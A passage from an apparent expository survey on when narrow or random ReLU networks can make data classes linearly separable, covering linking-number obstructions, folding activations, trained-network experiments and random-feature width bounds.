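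To find their linking number, we choose a direction of travel along each ring and look down from above. Each place where $X$ passes over $Y$ counts as $+1$ if $Y$ runs underneath from right to left and $-1$ if it runs from left to right, and the linking number is the total. Here $X$ passes over $Y$ only once, at $(1,0,0)$, with $Y$ directly below at $(1,0,-1)$, so the linking number is $1$ or $-1$, depending on the chosen directions.

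A more general definition uses the direction from a point $y$ on one curve to a point $x$ on the other,

$$G(x,y)=\frac{x-y}{\|x-y\|},$$

which is a point on the unit sphere. The linking number is the degree of $G$, meaning the signed number of pairs $(x,y)$ that produce a given direction. This number is the same for almost every direction, and choosing "straight up" gives the count of crossings. An integral due to Gauss gives the same integer and is convenient for numerical work.

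If the curves move or change shape without touching each other, $G$ changes continuously. An integer cannot change continuously, so the linking number stays fixed, even if a curve crosses itself.

### Why width 3 fails at every depth

Suppose a ReLU network of width 3 made the two rings linearly separable. The images of the rings would have to stay disjoint after every layer, because later layers cannot separate points that coincide. Ren and Lim track the linking number through the layers of such a network.

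1. **Separable curves have linking number zero.** If a plane separates two curves, shrink each one to a point on its own side. The curves never touch, so the linking number does not change. At the end, all pairs of points produce the same direction, so almost every direction has no pairs at all and the number is zero.

2. **Invertible affine maps preserve the linking number up to sign.** They never merge points, and the sign flips only if the map includes a reflection.

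3. **ReLU preserves the linking number if the images stay disjoint.** Move every point of both curves at once along a straight line to its image, so that at time $t$ it is at $H_t(x)=(1-t)x+t\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Two points $x$ and $y$ on different curves differ in some coordinate, say $x_i<y_i$. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)\le\mathrm{ReLU}(y_i)$. The $i$-th coordinate of $H_t(x)$ is therefore smaller than that of $H_t(y)$ at every time before $t=1$, and the points cannot collide on the way. By assumption they do not collide at $t=1$ either.

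4. **A non-invertible affine map makes linked curves collide.** Such a map $f$ ignores movement along some direction $v$. Suppose that $f(X)$ and $f(Y)$ were disjoint, and slide $Y$ along $v$. Since $f(Y)$ stays the same, $Y$ never touches $X$, and the linking number cannot change. But after a long enough slide a plane separates the curves, so the linking number must be zero, which contradicts the assumption that they were linked.

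The rings start with linking number $\pm1$. The fourth step rules out non-invertible weight matrices, including those of any layer with fewer than three units, and layers with invertible matrices keep the linking number at $\pm1$. The rings therefore cannot be linearly separable in the last hidden layer, however many layers the network has.

For example, dropping the third coordinate flattens the upright ring to the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$, which crosses the unit circle at $(1,0)$.

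### Other dimensions and activations

The same proof works in $d$ dimensions for two closed manifolds (smooth shapes without edges, such as circles and spheres). Their dimensions $m$ and $n$ must satisfy $m+n+1=d$, so that a pair of points, one from each manifold, has as many degrees of freedom as a direction in $\mathbb{R}^d$. If the manifolds' linking number is nonzero, no network of width $d$ can make them linearly separable. The activation function can be any continuous monotonic function, such as tanh or the sigmoid, because the third step uses only the order of the coordinates.

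A point and a circle around it in the plane are the case $m=0$, $n=1$, $d=2$, which covers Olah's disc and ring. Similarly, a network with ten units per layer can never separate a ball from a surrounding shell in ten dimensions, but a single layer of eleven units can if the gap is wide enough.

Yang (2025), in *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks*, had already used the degree of $G$ to show that the images of linked sets intersect under any network that has fewer outputs than inputs and is no wider than its input. Such a network therefore gives the centre of a ball the same output as some point on its surface. Yang's deformation for ReLU does not satisfy a composition rule that the proof assumes, but the conclusion still holds because this deformation also keeps distinct points apart until its final moment.

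An older obstruction concerns level sets, the sets of inputs on which a function takes a given value. Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, shows that narrow networks can approximate only functions whose level sets have no bounded pieces. This also rules out separating the disc from the ring, since the boundary between them would have to form a closed loop around the disc. It does not settle whether two interlocked rings can be separated as directly, because neither ring encloses the other.

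### One more unit per layer

Width 4 is enough for the rings, as an explicit network shows. Let $h$ be the zigzag function that equals $\tfrac12$ at $-1$, $-\tfrac12$ at $0$, $\tfrac12$ at $1$ and $-\tfrac12$ at $2$, with straight lines in between. The function

$$g(x)=|x_2|-|x_3|+h(x_1)$$

equals $|\sin t|+|\cos t|-\tfrac12$ on the horizontal ring and $\tfrac12-|\sin s|-|\cos s|$ on the upright one. Since $|\sin t|+|\cos t|$ is never less than 1, $g$ is at least $\tfrac12$ on the first ring and at most $-\tfrac12$ on the second. Three hidden layers of four units compute it:

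| Layer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1+1$ | $x_3+1$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ |
| 2 | $x_1+1$ | $\lvert x_2\rvert$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_3)$ |
| 3 | $x_1+1$ | $\lvert x_2\rvert-\lvert x_3\rvert+1$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)$ |

The entries without a ReLU are never negative on the rings, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. If $u_1,\dots,u_4$ are the outputs of the third layer, then $g=u_2-u_1+2u_3-2u_4-\tfrac12$. The fourth unit lets the network process one coordinate while it carries the other information forward.

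The general width threshold is also $d+1$. Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, prove that ReLU networks of width $d+1$ can approximate any continuous real-valued function on the $d$-dimensional unit cube, and that width $d$ is not enough. Ren and Lim apply this result to a continuous function that equals $i$ on class $i$. For any finite number of disjoint, closed and bounded classes, a network of width $d+1$ can therefore map each class $i$ to a short interval around $i$.

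With three or more classes, such intervals are argmax-separable but not one-versus-rest separable, as with the single output of a width-2 network. Further layers can again make the classes one-versus-rest separable by bending the line. A width of 3 is enough to add the bends one at a time, so the threshold of $d+1$ also holds for one-versus-rest separation when $d\ge2$.

### Folding the rings apart

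A network of width 3 can separate the rings if its activation function folds space. Ren and Lim unlink them with a sequence of absolute values. If every coordinate folds at once, two layers are enough:

| Step | Horizontal ring | Upright ring |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ 0)$ | $(1+\cos s,\ 0,\ \sin s)$ |
| Take absolute values | $(\lvert\cos t\rvert,\ \lvert\sin t\rvert,\ 0)$ | $(1+\cos s,\ 0,\ \lvert\sin s\rvert)$ |
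| Replace $x_1$ by $1-x_1$ and take absolute values | $(1-\lvert\cos t\rvert,\ \lvert\sin t\rvert,\ 0)$ | $(\lvert\cos s\rvert,\ 0,\ \lvert\sin s\rvert)$ |

The quantity $x_1+x_3-x_2$ is now at most 0 on the horizontal ring and at least 1 on the upright one, so the plane $x_1+x_3-x_2=\tfrac12$ separates them.

The impossibility proof fails here at its third step, because the absolute value can reverse the order of two numbers, such as $-2$ and $1$. The first fold reduces the linking number to zero, since it turns the horizontal ring into a quarter-circle that the curve traces back and forth. The curves are still not linearly separable after this fold, because the point $(1,0,0)$ of the horizontal ring lies midway between $(0,0,0)$ and $(2,0,0)$, which both belong to the upright ring. A linking number of zero is necessary for linear separability, but this example shows that it is not sufficient.

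Several common activation functions can fold the data. GELU and Swish look like smoothed versions of ReLU, but they dip below zero before rising, with a minimum at an input of about $-0.75$ for GELU and $-1.3$ for Swish. An affine layer can shift and scale the data so that the fold falls at this minimum.

**Skip connections.** A residual network adds the input of each block to its output. This lets it fold with ReLU alone, because

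$$|x|=x+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The factor of 2 matters because the function $x+a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has slope $1-a$ for negative $x$, so it folds only if $a$ is greater than 1. A residual network that moves its data in many very small steps therefore cannot fold. In the limit it becomes a neural ODE, which moves points along a continuous flow. Such a flow is invertible and preserves linking numbers.

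A skip connection can also be seen as extra width. On bounded data, an ordinary ReLU layer can imitate a block that folds one coordinate by using $d$ units to carry the coordinates forward and one more to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. The total of $d+1$ units matches the earlier threshold. This view also fits the main result of *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018), which concerns residual blocks with one hidden unit each.

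**Attention.** In a transformer, an attention layer replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average whose weights depend on the items themselves. Ren and Lim feed such a layer two copies of a coordinate $x$, marked with different position codes. With the weights they choose, the output at the second position simplifies to

$$x+1-\mathrm{sigmoid}(25x+3.5).$$

This function falls from about 0.69 at $x=-0.27$ to 0.03 just left of zero and then rises again, forming a rounded V. It works as a fold only near zero, and the data must first be scaled to fit. The result applies to transformers without residual connections or normalisation, which shows that attention can fold without a skip connection.

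### The "mild condition" for width $n$

Another theorem appears to contradict the impossibility result. In *Relocation of compact sets in R^n by diffeomorphisms*, Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2026) prove that networks of width $n$ can make closed and bounded classes in $\mathbb{R}^n$ linearly separable "under a mild condition". Their activation functions include leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive factor instead of replacing them with zero, as ReLU does. Leaky ReLU is monotonic, so Ren and Lim's theorem applies to it too.

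The condition is that disjoint balls, which may be smoothly bent and stretched, cover the data and each contain points of only one class. This excludes linked rings. Each ring is in one piece, so it would have to lie within a single ball. Each could then be shrunk to a point inside its own ball, so the linking number would be zero. The condition also excludes a disc inside a ring, because any ball in the plane that contains the ring contains the disc.

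When the condition holds, the proof first shrinks the data in each ball towards the ball's centre, then moves the small clumps one by one along paths that avoid the others. Such paths always exist in two or more dimensions. Together, these movements form a diffeomorphism, a smooth map with a smooth inverse. Earlier approximation theorems show that a network of width $n$, or $n+1$ for plain ReLU, can approximate this map closely enough. The proof gives no bound on the depth.

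For two classes, the condition is also necessary. Suppose a network of width $n$ with ReLU or leaky ReLU separates two closed and bounded classes. The separation has a positive margin, so a tiny change to the network preserves it. One can therefore make every weight matrix invertible and replace the activation function with a smooth, strictly increasing one that takes all real values. (Johnson's proof begins with a similar replacement.) The network is then a diffeomorphism. Two disjoint balls contain the separated images, and the network's inverse maps these balls to two disjoint bent balls around the original classes. At width $n$, a leaky ReLU network can therefore separate two such classes exactly when the condition holds.

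This criterion rules out more cases than the linking number does. The two curves of the Whitehead link have linking number zero but do not fit into disjoint balls, so width 3 is not enough to separate them either. Olah left open whether three units per layer are enough for every pair of curves that can be pulled apart. By this criterion, they are enough for leaky ReLU, because such curves fit into disjoint balls.

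With more than two classes, Yang and colleagues move the classes into a row of balls, which gives only argmax separation. Their theorem allows any target positions, so one could instead place small balls around a circle, where a line can separate each ball from the rest.

If the condition fails, one extra dimension is enough. Yang and colleagues prove that a network of width $n+1$ can separate any disjoint, closed and bounded classes. They also trained a network with four hidden layers of width 4 that separated points sampled from two interlocked rings.

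### Finite samples and small errors

Any finite sample meets the condition, because each point fits in its own small ball. The impossibility theorem therefore does not conflict with the width-2 networks of Hernández and Zuazua. Such a network can classify every sampled point of the two rings correctly, but the images of the complete rings still overlap between the samples. This construction needs more layers for a denser sample, and uses 12,007 hidden layers for 6,000 points in two classes.

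The theorem also doesn't stop a network from getting arbitrarily close to 100% accuracy. If one cuts an arbitrarily short arc out of one ring, the rest of that ring can slip off the other, and the cut ring and the whole ring fit into disjoint bent balls. A leaky ReLU network of width 3 can then separate everything except the missing arc. Olah expected trained networks to do something similar by stretching the tangled parts of the data as thin as possible, which can give high accuracy even though the classes remain tangled.

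### Trained networks on two rings

Ren and Lim tested their theory on 6,000 points from two slightly thickened rings, holding out a fifth of the points for validation. They trained 30 networks of each kind, all of width 3, from different random starts. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the held-out points.

| Depth | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, mean | 84.3 | 77.1 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 53.5 | 50.3 |
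| ReLU, best | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 54.4 |
| GELU, mean | 89.3 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 72.8 | 52.8 |
| GELU, best | 92.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.6 | 90.1 |
| ReLU with skip connections, mean | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
| ReLU with skip connections, best | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | – | – |

No plain ReLU network got above 92.8%, while the best GELU and residual networks reached 100%, as Ren and Lim predicted. However, the theorem does not explain the 92.8%, since a much deeper ReLU network could classify all 6,000 points correctly. Training also matters. At depths 5 to 12, some GELU runs reached 100%, so these networks can separate the classes, but the average run reached only 90 to 91%, close to the best ReLU runs.

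ReLU accuracy fell with depth, and at 20 layers the average ReLU network did no better than guessing. This fall is a failure of training too, because a deeper network can do everything a shallower one can. On bounded data, its extra layers can pass their input through unchanged.

Ren and Lim also measured the smallest distance between the two classes after each layer of their best networks of depth 5. In the ReLU network it fell from 0.83 at the input to 0.06 after the first layer and to zero after the second, so the classes had collided. The GELU network and the network with skip connections folded the rings apart and then widened the gap. The distance fell to 0.11 and then grew to 1.41 with GELU, and it fell to 0.38 and then grew to 3.73 with skip connections.

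### Linked spheres in higher dimensions

In five dimensions, two ordinary spheres can link in the same way as two rings do in three. Neither sphere encloses the other. Ren and Lim trained networks of width 5 and depth 5 on one or more separate copies of such a pair and recorded the best accuracy in 100 runs:

| Copies | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.6 | 93.5 | 87.9 | 80.2 |
| ReLU with skip connections | 100 | 94.1 | 85.4 | 80.9 |
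| GELU | 98.8 | 92.5 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| Swish | 97.0 | 92.0 | 91.6 | 84.3 |

With a single pair, plain ReLU already reaches 98.6% accuracy. Ren and Lim explain that a network can misclassify a small region around the link, which takes up a smaller share of the volume in higher dimensions. More copies create more such regions, and GELU and Swish then lead by about four percentage points. With ten or more copies, skip connections give no clear advantage over plain ReLU, although in theory they can fold as well as GELU and Swish, so something besides the ability to fold must also limit these networks.

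The threshold of $d+1$ is also hard to see in trained networks. For ten linked pairs in seven dimensions, the mean accuracy of ReLU networks was 87.9% at width 7 and 86.7% at width 8, where the obstruction disappears. Accuracy then rose gradually to 95.4% at width 14 and 99.4% at width 28. Width 8 is enough only if the network is deep enough and training finds the right weights, and these networks had a depth of 5.

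### Links between classes of images

Ren and Lim also looked for links in CIFAR-10. They enlarged the training set to about a million images by flipping, cropping and recolouring, and projected it onto the three directions in which it varies most. They joined neighbouring points of each class into closed loops and computed the linking numbers of loops from different classes. In eleven repetitions, 27 of the 45 pairs of classes were linked more than 70% of the time, and 8 were linked less than 30% of the time. Deer and dogs were linked in 91% of repetitions, while frogs and ships were linked in 18%.

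They next trained convolutional networks in which no layer had more than 3,072 outputs, the number of values in an input image. Without skip connections, the best non-monotonic activation function beat the best monotonic one by 1.2 percentage points on deer and dogs (90.8% against 89.6%), but by only 0.1 points on frogs and ships. With skip connections, the advantage disappeared. On birds and deer, GELU's lead over ReLU was largest, at 6.5 points, for test images near a detected link. There were only 31 such images, so the lead amounts to about two images.

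Classifiers also confused strongly linked pairs about three times as often as weakly linked ones. Ren and Lim stress that this is only a correlation. Deer and dogs look more alike than frogs and ships do, which could explain both the confusion and the links.

The projection to three dimensions is a more serious limitation. When Ren and Lim used random projections, they found links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs, so links are common in three dimensions. Such a link also doesn't imply that the original images are linked. Two smooth classes of dimensions $m$ and $n$ in $d$-dimensional space can always slide apart if $m+n$ is less than $d-1$, because the directions from one class to the other then cannot cover every possible direction, and one class can move away along a missing one. Two classes of CIFAR-10 images can therefore be linked only if their dimensions add up to at least 3,071, which is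 implausible if images of a class vary in relatively few ways, as researchers commonly assume.

Olah has also become more sceptical of the approach. In a 2025 online discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), a post based on the 2014 essay, Olah wrote that topology had sometimes been useful but had led to little progress in a decade of trying to understand what happens inside neural networks.

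## Separation by random layers without training

The obstructions to narrow networks disappear once the layers are wider than the input, and with enough width the hidden weights can be random. Extra units don't prevent separation, because the final hyperplane can give them weight zero. If some small set of units would separate the classes, and a random unit has a positive chance of being close enough to any given member of that set, then a wide enough random layer almost certainly contains units that match the whole set closely enough to separate the classes. The required width depends on that chance, which can be extremely small.

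### Random units, gaps and Gaussian width

Dirksen and colleagues define a random ReLU layer with $n$ units as

$$\Phi(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}\;\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),$$

where the entries of $W$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers and the entries of $b$ are uniform on $[-\lambda,\lambda]$. ReLU switches off about half the units at a typical point, and the factor $\sqrt{2/n}$ compensates for this, so the layer roughly preserves distances between nearby points. Networks usually start training from random weights too, but often with zero biases. Here the biases are essential. A hyperplane with zero bias passes through the origin, so it can never pass between $x$ and $2x$.

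Let $x$ and $y$ be two points a distance $\delta$ apart. For a random weight vector $g$, $g\cdot x$ and $g\cdot y$ differ by about $0.8\,\delta$ on average. If $\lambda$ is large enough for the hyperplanes to reach all the data, a uniform bias puts the hyperplane between the points with probability about $0.4\,\delta/\lambda$. In half of these cases the unit is off at $x$ and on at $y$. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\lambda=2$, about ten units in a thousand are off at $x$ and on at $y$.

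Cutting between two whole sets is harder, and the difficulty depends on their Gaussian width. The Gaussian width of a set $T$ is

$$w(T)=\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{x\in T}\,g\cdot x,$$

the average extent of $T$ in a random Gaussian direction $g$. The unit ball in $d$ dimensions has a width of about $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for $d=784$. A flat $k$-dimensional disc of radius 1 has a width of only about $\sqrt k$, whatever the dimension of the space around it. For $N$ points in the unit ball, the width is at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$, or 4.7 for 60,000 points, and filling in their convex hull does not increase it.

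### How two random layers divide the work

Dirksen and colleagues take two bounded classes, $X^+$ and $X^-$, that are at least $\delta$ apart, and cover each with small balls. Their proof adapts the 2015 construction of An and colleagues by replacing the chosen weights with random ones.

The first layer makes each small ball of $X^-$ linearly separable from the whole of $X^+$. If $c$ is the centre of one ball of $X^-$, the sum of the outputs of all units that are off at $c$ is zero at $c$ and positive at the centre of any ball of $X^+$. It is positive because a fraction of about $\delta/\lambda$ of the units are off at $c$ and on at the $X^+$ centre. A threshold on the sum therefore separates $c$ from all the centres of $X^+$, with a margin of order $\delta^2/\lambda$. The chance that some pair of centres has too few such units falls exponentially with $n$, so $n$ only has to grow with the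 logarithm of the number of pairs. Since the layer roughly preserves short distances, small balls stay small, and the same threshold also separates the balls.

The second layer combines these cuts. For each piece of $X^-$, it must have a unit that is on throughout the piece and off on all of $X^+$. The sum of these units' outputs is positive on $X^-$ and zero on $X^+$, so a hyperplane separates the classes.

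The first layer guarantees that a suitable hyperplane exists for each piece, but a random unit in the second layer produces one only by chance. Dirksen and colleagues prove a lower bound on this probability, and the bound shrinks exponentially with the squared Gaussian width of the set of differences between points on the two sides. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. With 784 coordinates, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.04. The second layer must be wide enough to compensate for the low probability, which is why the theorem contains an exponential factor.

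### Widths for points, balls and general sets

For classes in the unit ball, the second layer's width contains the factor

$$\exp\!\Big(C\,(\alpha^2+\lambda^2)\,\lambda^6\,\delta^{-8}\log(\lambda/\delta)\Big),$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ depends on the data. The table shows $\alpha$ up to a constant, and how the first layer's width grows if $\delta$, $\lambda$ and the probability of success stay fixed. $N^+$ and $N^-$ count the points or balls in each class.

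| Data | First-layer width | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Finite sets | $\log(N^+N^-)$ | $\sqrt{\log N^+}$ |
| Balls of radius $\rho$, at most of order $\delta^2/\lambda$ | $d+\log(N^+N^-)$ | $\rho\sqrt d+\sqrt{\log N^+}$ |
| General sets | At most of order $d$ | $w(X^-)+w(X^+)$ |

For finite sets, the factor is a power of $N^+$ whose exponent depends on $\lambda$ and $\delta$. One hidden layer of $N$ units with chosen weights can fit any labels on $N$ points, so Dirksen and colleagues expect that a better proof could reduce the exponent. For balls, the factor is exponential in $\rho^2d$, so it stays bounded only if the radius $\rho$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$. For general sets, the factor can be exponential in $d$.

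The exponential bound is smaller when the classes have low-dimensional structure. If they lie in $N$ subspaces of dimension $k$, then $\alpha$ is at most of order $\sqrt k+\sqrt{\log N}$, so the exponent depends on $k$ instead of $d$. If they lie in the convex hull of $N$ points, the bound is the same as for $N$ separate points, even though the classes may be infinite.

The most general version of the theorem also treats the two classes differently. Its exponent contains the Gaussian width of all of $X^+$ but only the width of the largest piece of $X^-$, and the theorem depends on the number of pieces of $X^-$ only through its logarithm. A ball of radius about $1/\sqrt d$ inside a large sphere is therefore an easy case, even though covering the sphere takes exponentially many pieces.

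None of these bounds gives a usable size. At $\delta=0.1$, the factor $\delta^{-8}$ is already 100 million, and it sits inside an exponential.

### A single random layer

One random ReLU layer is enough for bounded classes with a gap, as Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, prove. For finite classes, the proof numbers the points by decreasing distance from the origin. Unit $i$ must be on at point $x_i$ and off at every later point of the other class. Such a unit exists because a later point $y$ is no further out than $x_i$ and at least $\delta$ away from it, so

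$$\delta^2\le\|x_i-y\|^2\le 2\|x_i\|^2-2\,x_i\cdot y .$$

Every such $y$ therefore falls short of $x_i$ by at least $\delta^2/(2\|x_i\|)$ along the direction of $x_i$, so a hyperplane nearly perpendicular to that direction can separate $x_i$ from all of them.

One can then choose the output weights from the last point back to the first. Each unit's weight has the sign of its point's class and is large enough to outweigh all the later units combined at that point. Earlier units cannot make the sign wrong, because those of the other class are off at that point. The argument resembles the proof that $N$ units can memorise $N$ points, which uses a triangular matrix.

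Each weight must be large enough to outweigh the ones already chosen, so the weights can grow exponentially, and the guaranteed margin shrinks exponentially with the number of points. For ten points in the unit disc with a gap of 0.5, the guaranteed margin is about $5\times10^{-22}$, which is too small to give a useful guarantee about new data. For infinite classes, the number of covering balls replaces the number of points, and it can grow exponentially with $d$.

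The width is exponential in $d$ because the random weight vector must point almost exactly towards $x_i$. For the same ten points and a 95% chance of success, the theorem's width is about 43,000 units if the weight vectors are uniform on the unit circle and about $4\times10^{17}$ in ten dimensions, whereas ten units with chosen weights would be enough in either case.

A second theorem replaces $d$ in the exponent with a number $k$ proportional to the squared Gaussian width of the data plus the squared radius. Ghosal and colleagues present this as overcoming the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth of the resources needed as dimension increases, which is fair for data of small Gaussian width. For classes that fill a ball in all directions, however, $k$ is again at least of order $d$.

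### Classes on subspaces

The exponential disappears under a much stronger assumption. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, assume that each of two classes is an $r$-dimensional subspace and that the two meet only at the origin. Their layer has Gaussian weights $w_1,\dots,w_D$ and no biases, and it squares each coordinate instead of applying ReLU. If $\theta$ is the smallest angle between the subspaces and $\eta$ the allowed probability of failure, a width $D$ of order

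$$\frac{r^3}{\sin^2\theta}\,\log\frac{r}{\eta}$$

is enough, whatever the dimension of the space around them.

Squaring suits this data because a subspace that contains $x$ also contains $-x$, and the output $\sum_n v_n(w_n\cdot x)^2$ is a quadratic form, which takes the same value at both. For instance, the centred XOR points lie on two perpendicular lines through the origin, and $(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2=4x_1x_2$ is positive at the points on one line and negative at those on the other. The proof sets $v_n=1$ if $w_n$ has a longer projection onto the first subspace than onto the second, and $v_n=-1$ otherwise. With enough terms to average out the randomness, the positive terms outweigh the negative ones on the first subspace, and the reverse holds on the second.

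The theorem excludes the origin, where the classes touch, and it gives no margin. Halving $x$ divides its features by four, so the features of points near the origin come arbitrarily close to the hyperplane.

Xu and colleagues have experiments for ReLU but no proof. On synthetic subspaces, the widths that ReLU and squaring needed grew similarly with $r$ and with the number of classes. On 10,000 raw images from CIFAR-10 or Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 2,048 to 4,096 random features gave nearly perfect training accuracy. Their bound for ten classes of dimension 10 is of order $90^3=729{,}000$ features, but they compare the experimental widths with $r^3\approx1{,}000$, which is the formula for two classes. The accuracy is also weak evidence about the images, because 10,000 points are not far above Cover's threshold of about 8,000 for 4,096 features, and separating one class in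 ten from the rest is easier than splitting the data in half.

### Unbounded classes and pointed cones

Liu and Yang ask when random layers can separate classes that extend to infinity. Their convex-cover criterion determines when layers with chosen weights can do this, but random weights need one more condition. Suppose each class is a finite union of closed convex cells, and cells from opposite classes are a positive distance apart. For each pair of cells from opposite classes, let $D$ be the closed cone generated by all differences $x-y$, where $x$ is in the positive cell and $y$ is in the negative one. The condition is that $D$ is pointed, meaning it contains no complete line.

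Without this condition, a single random unit has no chance of separating the two cells. The weight vector $g$ of a separating hyperplane must satisfy $g\cdot z\ge0$ for every $z$ in $D$. If $D$ contains both $v$ and $-v$, then $g\cdot v=0$, which has probability zero for a Gaussian vector. Conversely, Liu and Yang prove that if $D$ is pointed, a random hyperplane separates the pair with positive probability, given a suitable range of biases. Bounded cells with a gap between them always meet the condition.

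When all the cones are pointed, two random ReLU layers separate the classes with a positive margin. Let $\omega$ be the largest Gaussian width among the cones, each measured on its set of unit vectors. With the other parameters fixed, widths of order $1+\omega^2$ suffice for both layers, which is at most linear in the dimension that the cones span. By contrast, Dirksen and colleagues use a second layer whose width is exponential in the squared Gaussian width.

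The improvement comes from using the units collectively. Dirksen and colleagues rely on a single unit to cut off a whole piece. Liu and Yang instead choose output weights so that a weighted average of many units approximates a polynomial with the right sign on each class, so no single unit has to separate anything.

The second layer's width is still exponential in the number of cells in one class, in the squared ratio of the cells' distance from the origin to the gap, and in $1/\kappa$. Here $\kappa$, the cone depth, measures how far the narrowest set of separating directions is from disappearing. For a round cone of half-angle $\beta$, it is $\cos\beta$. If the classes are made of isolated points, each point is a cell, so the bound is exponential in the number of points, whereas the bound of Dirksen and colleagues grows only as a power of that number. A curved class in high dimensions may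 also need very many convex cells.

### Three strips that random layers cannot separate

A gap between two classes is not enough to ensure that random layers can separate them. Liu and Yang show this with three parallel strips in the plane that extend to the right without end. The positive class consists of the points with $x_1\ge0$ and $1\le|x_2|\le2$, and the negative class of those with $x_1\ge0$ and $|x_2|\le\tfrac12$, so the gap is $\tfrac12$. With probability one, a random ReLU network of any fixed depth and widths fails to separate these classes, even if one chooses the final hyperplane after seeing the network.

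The reason is that far enough to the right, only the weight on $x_1$ determines whether a first-layer unit is on, because $x_2$ and the bias are bounded. No unit switches there, so the layer is affine on the far part of all three strips. The same holds for each later layer. For large $t$, the whole network $F$ therefore satisfies

$$F(t,0)=\tfrac12F(t,1)+\tfrac12F(t,-1).$$

The image of a negative point is the midpoint of the images of two positive points, so no hyperplane can separate the classes.

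Two hand-chosen units are enough to separate the classes. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)-\tfrac34$ is at least $\tfrac14$ on the positive class and at most $-\tfrac14$ on the negative one. It works because both units give $x_1$ a weight of exactly zero, which has probability zero under a Gaussian draw. With a very small nonzero weight, the separation would still fail, but at a larger $x_1$.

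Cutting the strips off at length $\ell$ makes the classes bounded, and wide random layers can separate them again. The cone depth is then $1/\sqrt{1+4\ell^2}$, or about 0.05 for $\ell=10$, so the widths the theorem requires grow exponentially with $\ell$.

### A matching lower bound

The quadratic dependence on Gaussian width cannot be improved in general. Liu and Yang's example uses a round cone in $\mathbb{R}^r$ with half-angle $\beta$ around the first axis. The positive class consists of this cone, shifted so that its tip is at $\tfrac32$ on the axis, and the point at $-\tfrac12$ on the same axis. The negative class is the positive class reflected through the origin.

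If the first layer has $n<r$ units, its weight matrix $W$ sends a whole subspace to zero. If this subspace contains a direction $v$ strictly inside the cone, then for large $t$ the point $tv$ is in the positive class and $-tv$ is in the negative class. $W$ sends both points to zero, so no later layer can separate them. To avoid this, the rows of $W$ must span a subspace that captures at least $\sin^2\beta$ of the squared length of the axis vector. A random $n$-dimensional subspace captures $n/r$ on average, so by Markov's inequality the probability of meeting this condition is at most $n/(r\sin^2\beta)$.

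The same lower bound applies to the second layer, and widening one layer does not lower it for the other. With $\beta=45°$ and a 75% chance of success, each layer needs at least $3r/8$ units. The squared Gaussian width is also of order $r$, so the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor.

### Tests with certified margins

Liu and Yang also tested how the required width depends on geometry, using four ellipsoidal discs in 1,024 dimensions arranged like XOR. They computed bounds on the network's output over each entire disc, so a success holds for every point in the class, not just a sample. The table shows the narrowest pair of layers, by total width, that succeeded in at least 190 of 200 random draws. The cones span 128 dimensions throughout.

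| $\omega^2$ | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 40 | 56 | 56 |
| Second layer | 12 | 24 | 40 | 80 | 112 | 160 | 256 |

When they instead held $\omega^2$ near 0.5 and raised the number of dimensions from 32 to 512, the best pair stayed at 16 and 24 units. This supports the claim that Gaussian width matters more than the number of dimensions.

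The second layer matches the theory less closely. From $\omega^2=0.5$ onwards, each step of 0.5 multiplies its width by 1.4 to 2, which looks more like exponential growth than the linear growth in $\omega^2$ given by the theorem. The measured widths are still compatible with the theorem, because its constant is large enough to allow for any growth over such a short range. The certified bounds are also conservative, so narrower layers may have separated the discs without passing the test.

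### The four results compared

| Source | Classes | Random layers | Sufficient width | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirksen and colleagues | Bounded, with a gap | Two ReLU layers with biases | First: polynomial in Gaussian width. Second: exponential in its square | Positive |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Bounded, with a gap | One ReLU layer with biases | Exponential in $d$, or in squared Gaussian width | Positive, but exponentially small in the number of pieces |
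| Xu and colleagues | Two $r$-dimensional subspaces that meet only at the origin | One squaring layer without biases | Order $r^3\log r$ | None |
| Liu and Yang | Finite unions of convex cells, possibly unbounded, with gaps and pointed cones | Two ReLU layers with biases | Quadratic in Gaussian width, exponential in the number of cells | Positive |

The first three results extend to $K$ classes by separating each class from the rest. Dirksen and colleagues apply their theorem to each class against the union of the others and add up the probabilities of failure. Ghosal and colleagues do the same with $K$ times the width. Xu and colleagues must fit the other $K-1$ subspaces into a single larger one, so $(K-1)r$ replaces $r$ in the width and must be less than $d/2$. Their result therefore doesn't cover one of their own test cases, in which ten classes of dimension about 10 lie in a 128-dimensional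 space, although a linear classifier on random features still reached about 99% accuracy there.

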